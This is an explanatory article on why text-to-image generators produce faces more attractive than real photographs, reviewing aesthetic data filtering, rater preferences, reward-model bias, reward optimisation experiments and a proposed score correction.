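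Human ratings do exist for a later model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) lists it among the models without preference training, based on a survey of developers' documentation. People rated its faces 1.19 points above photographs, compared with 1.38 for Qwen-Image, which did have preference training. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

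The attractive faces could come from the models' training photographs. Web images with captions such as "doctor" or "lawyer" may include many staged pictures of good-looking people. The audit also asked for a person facing the camera, which would favour the style of a professional portrait. Guidance could then exaggerate whatever distinguishes such portraits from other pictures. The audit can't test these possibilities because it compares the diffusion models with general collections of photographs instead of their own training images.

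### Filtering training images by taste

Developers can also introduce raters' preferences before any preference training, by choosing which images to train on. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, version 1.5 started from version 1.2 and continued training on "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", a set of web images that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor program scored highly.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) traces how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built this predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. About 60% of its training images came from an online photography contest, 34% were AI images that enthusiasts had generated and rated, and 6% were web images with ratings from 18 volunteers. Schuhmann weighted the three sets according to what he called his "subjective taste".

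Taylor and colleagues also found that images were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5 on the predictor if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men. Among paintings, realistic portraits, landscapes and city scenes scored highest. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the image company Krea, which similarly found the predictor "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures".

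A preference for pictures of women can't by itself explain the audit's results, because most of its prompts specified the person's sex and the gap exists for both men and women. A preference for soft textures could contribute if it selects photographs of people with smooth skin. Taylor and colleagues compared captions and did not rate the faces, and their threshold of 6.5 is much stricter than the 5 used for Stable Diffusion.

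The possible size of the effect depends on how closely the predictor's scores track facial attractiveness. If the correlation is 0.3 and both quantities follow bell curves, keeping the higher-scoring half of the photographs would raise average attractiveness by 0.24 standard deviations, and keeping the top tenth would raise it by 0.53. Filtering could then explain part of a one-standard-deviation gap, but it would have to be very selective to explain all of it.

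Krea says it avoided heavy filtering of this kind for its own generator. Lee, Millon and colleagues' *Krea 2 Technical Report* argues that aesthetic scores introduce hidden biases, and says the developers used them in the first stage of training only to discard extremely poor images. But the developers later fine-tuned the model on a small, hand-picked set of "highly aesthetic images", trained it on their own staff's preferences and used a model of those preferences to reward it. Taste can thus enter a single generator at several stages, and you can't tell from the finished model which stage mattered most.

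### Raters mistake beauty for image quality

Preference training can favour attractive faces only if raters prefer images that contain them. Mannering and colleagues tested this with 47 participants, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked.

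The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws in generated images couldn't affect it. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image. This tendency was stronger under instructions that mentioned aesthetics, but it also appeared under instructions about quality. Faces that looked more familiar didn't rank significantly higher, so the results don't support the idea that raters choose average faces because they seem familiar.

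Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so choosing a face may have made them find it more attractive. The photographs may also have differed in sharpness or lighting, although none was labeled "blurry" in the original collection.

The preference could affect public leaderboards, which rank generators by asking visitors to choose between two images. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate such a contest, scoring it with the Elo system used to rank chess players. They matched the less attractive real faces against the more attractive generated ones. The generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

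When Mannering and colleagues instead matched the more attractive real faces against the less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points. But the difference in attractiveness was also smaller in this contest, at 10 points out of 100 compared with 34 in the first. The researchers built these match-ups to expose a weakness, so the 124 points don't measure how much any real leaderboard is distorted.

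### Reward models learn the same preference

Mannering and colleagues then tested five reward models trained on human judgements of images. They used an image editor to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive", in 100 celebrity portraits, producing 16,000 images. They compared the strength of each edit with the change in each reward model's score.

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among the 40 features |
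|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

ImageReward's raters had instructions about accuracy and harmlessness, with less emphasis on personal taste, which may be why its correlation is the weakest. This explanation fits the effect of wording in the ranking experiment.

An edit meant to change attractiveness may also change makeup, apparent age or image quality. So Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs, using only HPSv3 because the other models were trained mostly on generated images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two separate collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

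Mannering and colleagues tested CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as controls, and attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest features for either. Several of the reward models began as versions of CLIP, so their preference for attractive faces probably came from the human judgements added later. The aesthetics predictor is a less suitable control. Mannering and colleagues say it wasn't trained on human preferences, but Taylor and colleagues show that it was trained on people's ratings of images. Its result suggests that training on human ratings doesn't always make a model favour attractive faces. It is also some evidence against aesthetic filtering as the main cause of the gap.

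### Attractiveness rises during tuning

A small preference for attractive faces in the reward could make generated faces much more attractive. Suppose attractiveness follows a bell curve in the starting model, and the reward rises by 0.1 for each standard deviation of attractiveness. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential factor moves it without changing its width, so the ideal tuned model would shift by 0.1/β standard deviations. With β = 0.1, the average face would become one standard deviation more attractive, which is about the size of the gap in the audit. With a reward difference of only 0.1 between two faces, raters would choose the more attractive one just slightly more than half the time.

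Mannering and colleagues tested the prediction by tuning two diffusion models. They used HPSv2.1 as the reward for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore for a small face generator. They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a network trained on human labels. In both models, average attractiveness rose over three rounds of training. The faces also became younger and more often female, so changes in age and gender may account for part of the rise.

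The ReNO method leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts its starting noise to raise the reward. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α at first produced faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 adjustments guided by the reward model HPSv2.1, the reward had risen from 0.284 to 0.348 and average attractiveness had risen to 0.87, although the images now contradicted the prompt. For another generator, SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

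This is strong evidence that optimising for these rewards can make faces more attractive. It doesn't show how large this effect is in commercial preference training, because developers often combine several rewards, including some for following the prompt. Krea, for example, checks each image against a list of the prompt's requirements.

### Do reward models explain the racial ordering?

Reward models also favour some racial groups. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with images of people from known groups, made from prompts that didn't mention race, and used ReNO to raise the reward. With HPS as the reward, a classifier labelled 89% of the images of non-White people as White after optimisation. The share was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. CLIP isn't trained on human preferences, so preference data can't be the only source of this tendency.

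But these scores don't match the audit's racial ordering. HPS and ImageReward gave their lowest scores to images of Asian people, while the audit's least attractive faces came from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people. The audit's prompts also named the group, which makes a reward less able to change the group shown.

Results from older generators give some reason to suspect that later stages of training widen the racial gap in scores. White faces scored higher than Black faces on SCUT by 0.26 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.31 for 2.1, compared with an average of 0.61 for all 27 generators and about 1.1 for FLUX.2. But the gap was only 0.25 for Sana, from 2025, and the generators differ in too many ways to attribute the larger gaps to preference training.

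### Correcting the scores

If a reward model favours attractive faces, developers can subtract the preference from its scores. Mannering and colleagues calculate a corrected score

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁,

where S is the original score, A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, and β₀ and β₁ are numbers to be fitted (unrelated to the KL coefficient). If each standard deviation of attractiveness adds 0.3 points to the score, for example, setting β₀ to −0.3 per standard deviation removes the advantage. To choose the two numbers, they minimise

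(S − Ŝ)² + λ × I(A; Ŝ).

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The weight λ balances the two terms.

The correction was fitted on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested on another 9,000. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction, and none exceeded 0.11 after it.

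The correction depends on software that predicts attractiveness, so it inherits that software's biases. It is meant only for prompts that don't ask for an attractive person. Mannering and colleagues applied it to the scores of finished images and didn't train a generator with it. Asking raters about image quality instead of personal taste might keep some of the bias out of the data.

### Which causes are established

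Of the possible causes, preference training has the strongest experimental evidence that it can raise attractiveness. Researchers have found that raters prefer attractive faces and reward models score them higher, and optimising for those scores made generated faces more attractive. But preference training can't be the only cause, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained without it and still produced faces much more attractive than photographs.

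The selection of training photographs is the most plausible explanation for that earlier gap, but the evidence is indirect. Confirming it would require showing that the faces in Stable Diffusion's training images are about as attractive as the ones it generates. Averageness probably contributes a little. It is consistent with StyleGAN2's faces being more attractive than its training photographs, but the measured differences in face shape are too small to explain most of the gap in newer models.

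Publicly available models allow a first test of whether filtering training images by aesthetic score makes generated faces more attractive. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, CompVis trained version 1.1 without an aesthetic filter, then continued from it for 515,000 steps on images with an aesthetic score above 5 to produce version 1.2. If people found version 1.2's faces more attractive, filtering would be a likely reason, though longer training and the removal of small or watermarked images could also contribute.

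In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train two copies of version 1.1 for the same number of steps, one on filtered images and one on a random selection of the same size. They would then tune each copy twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with the corrected scores. At every stage, people would rate the generated faces alongside faces from training images with similar captions.

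A difference between the two copies before tuning would measure the effect of filtering. If the generated faces were already more attractive than those in their own training images, averageness or guidance could be responsible, and sampling again without guidance would help distinguish these causes. If attractiveness rose during tuning with the ordinary reward but not with the corrected one, the raters' preference for attractive faces would have caused the rise.
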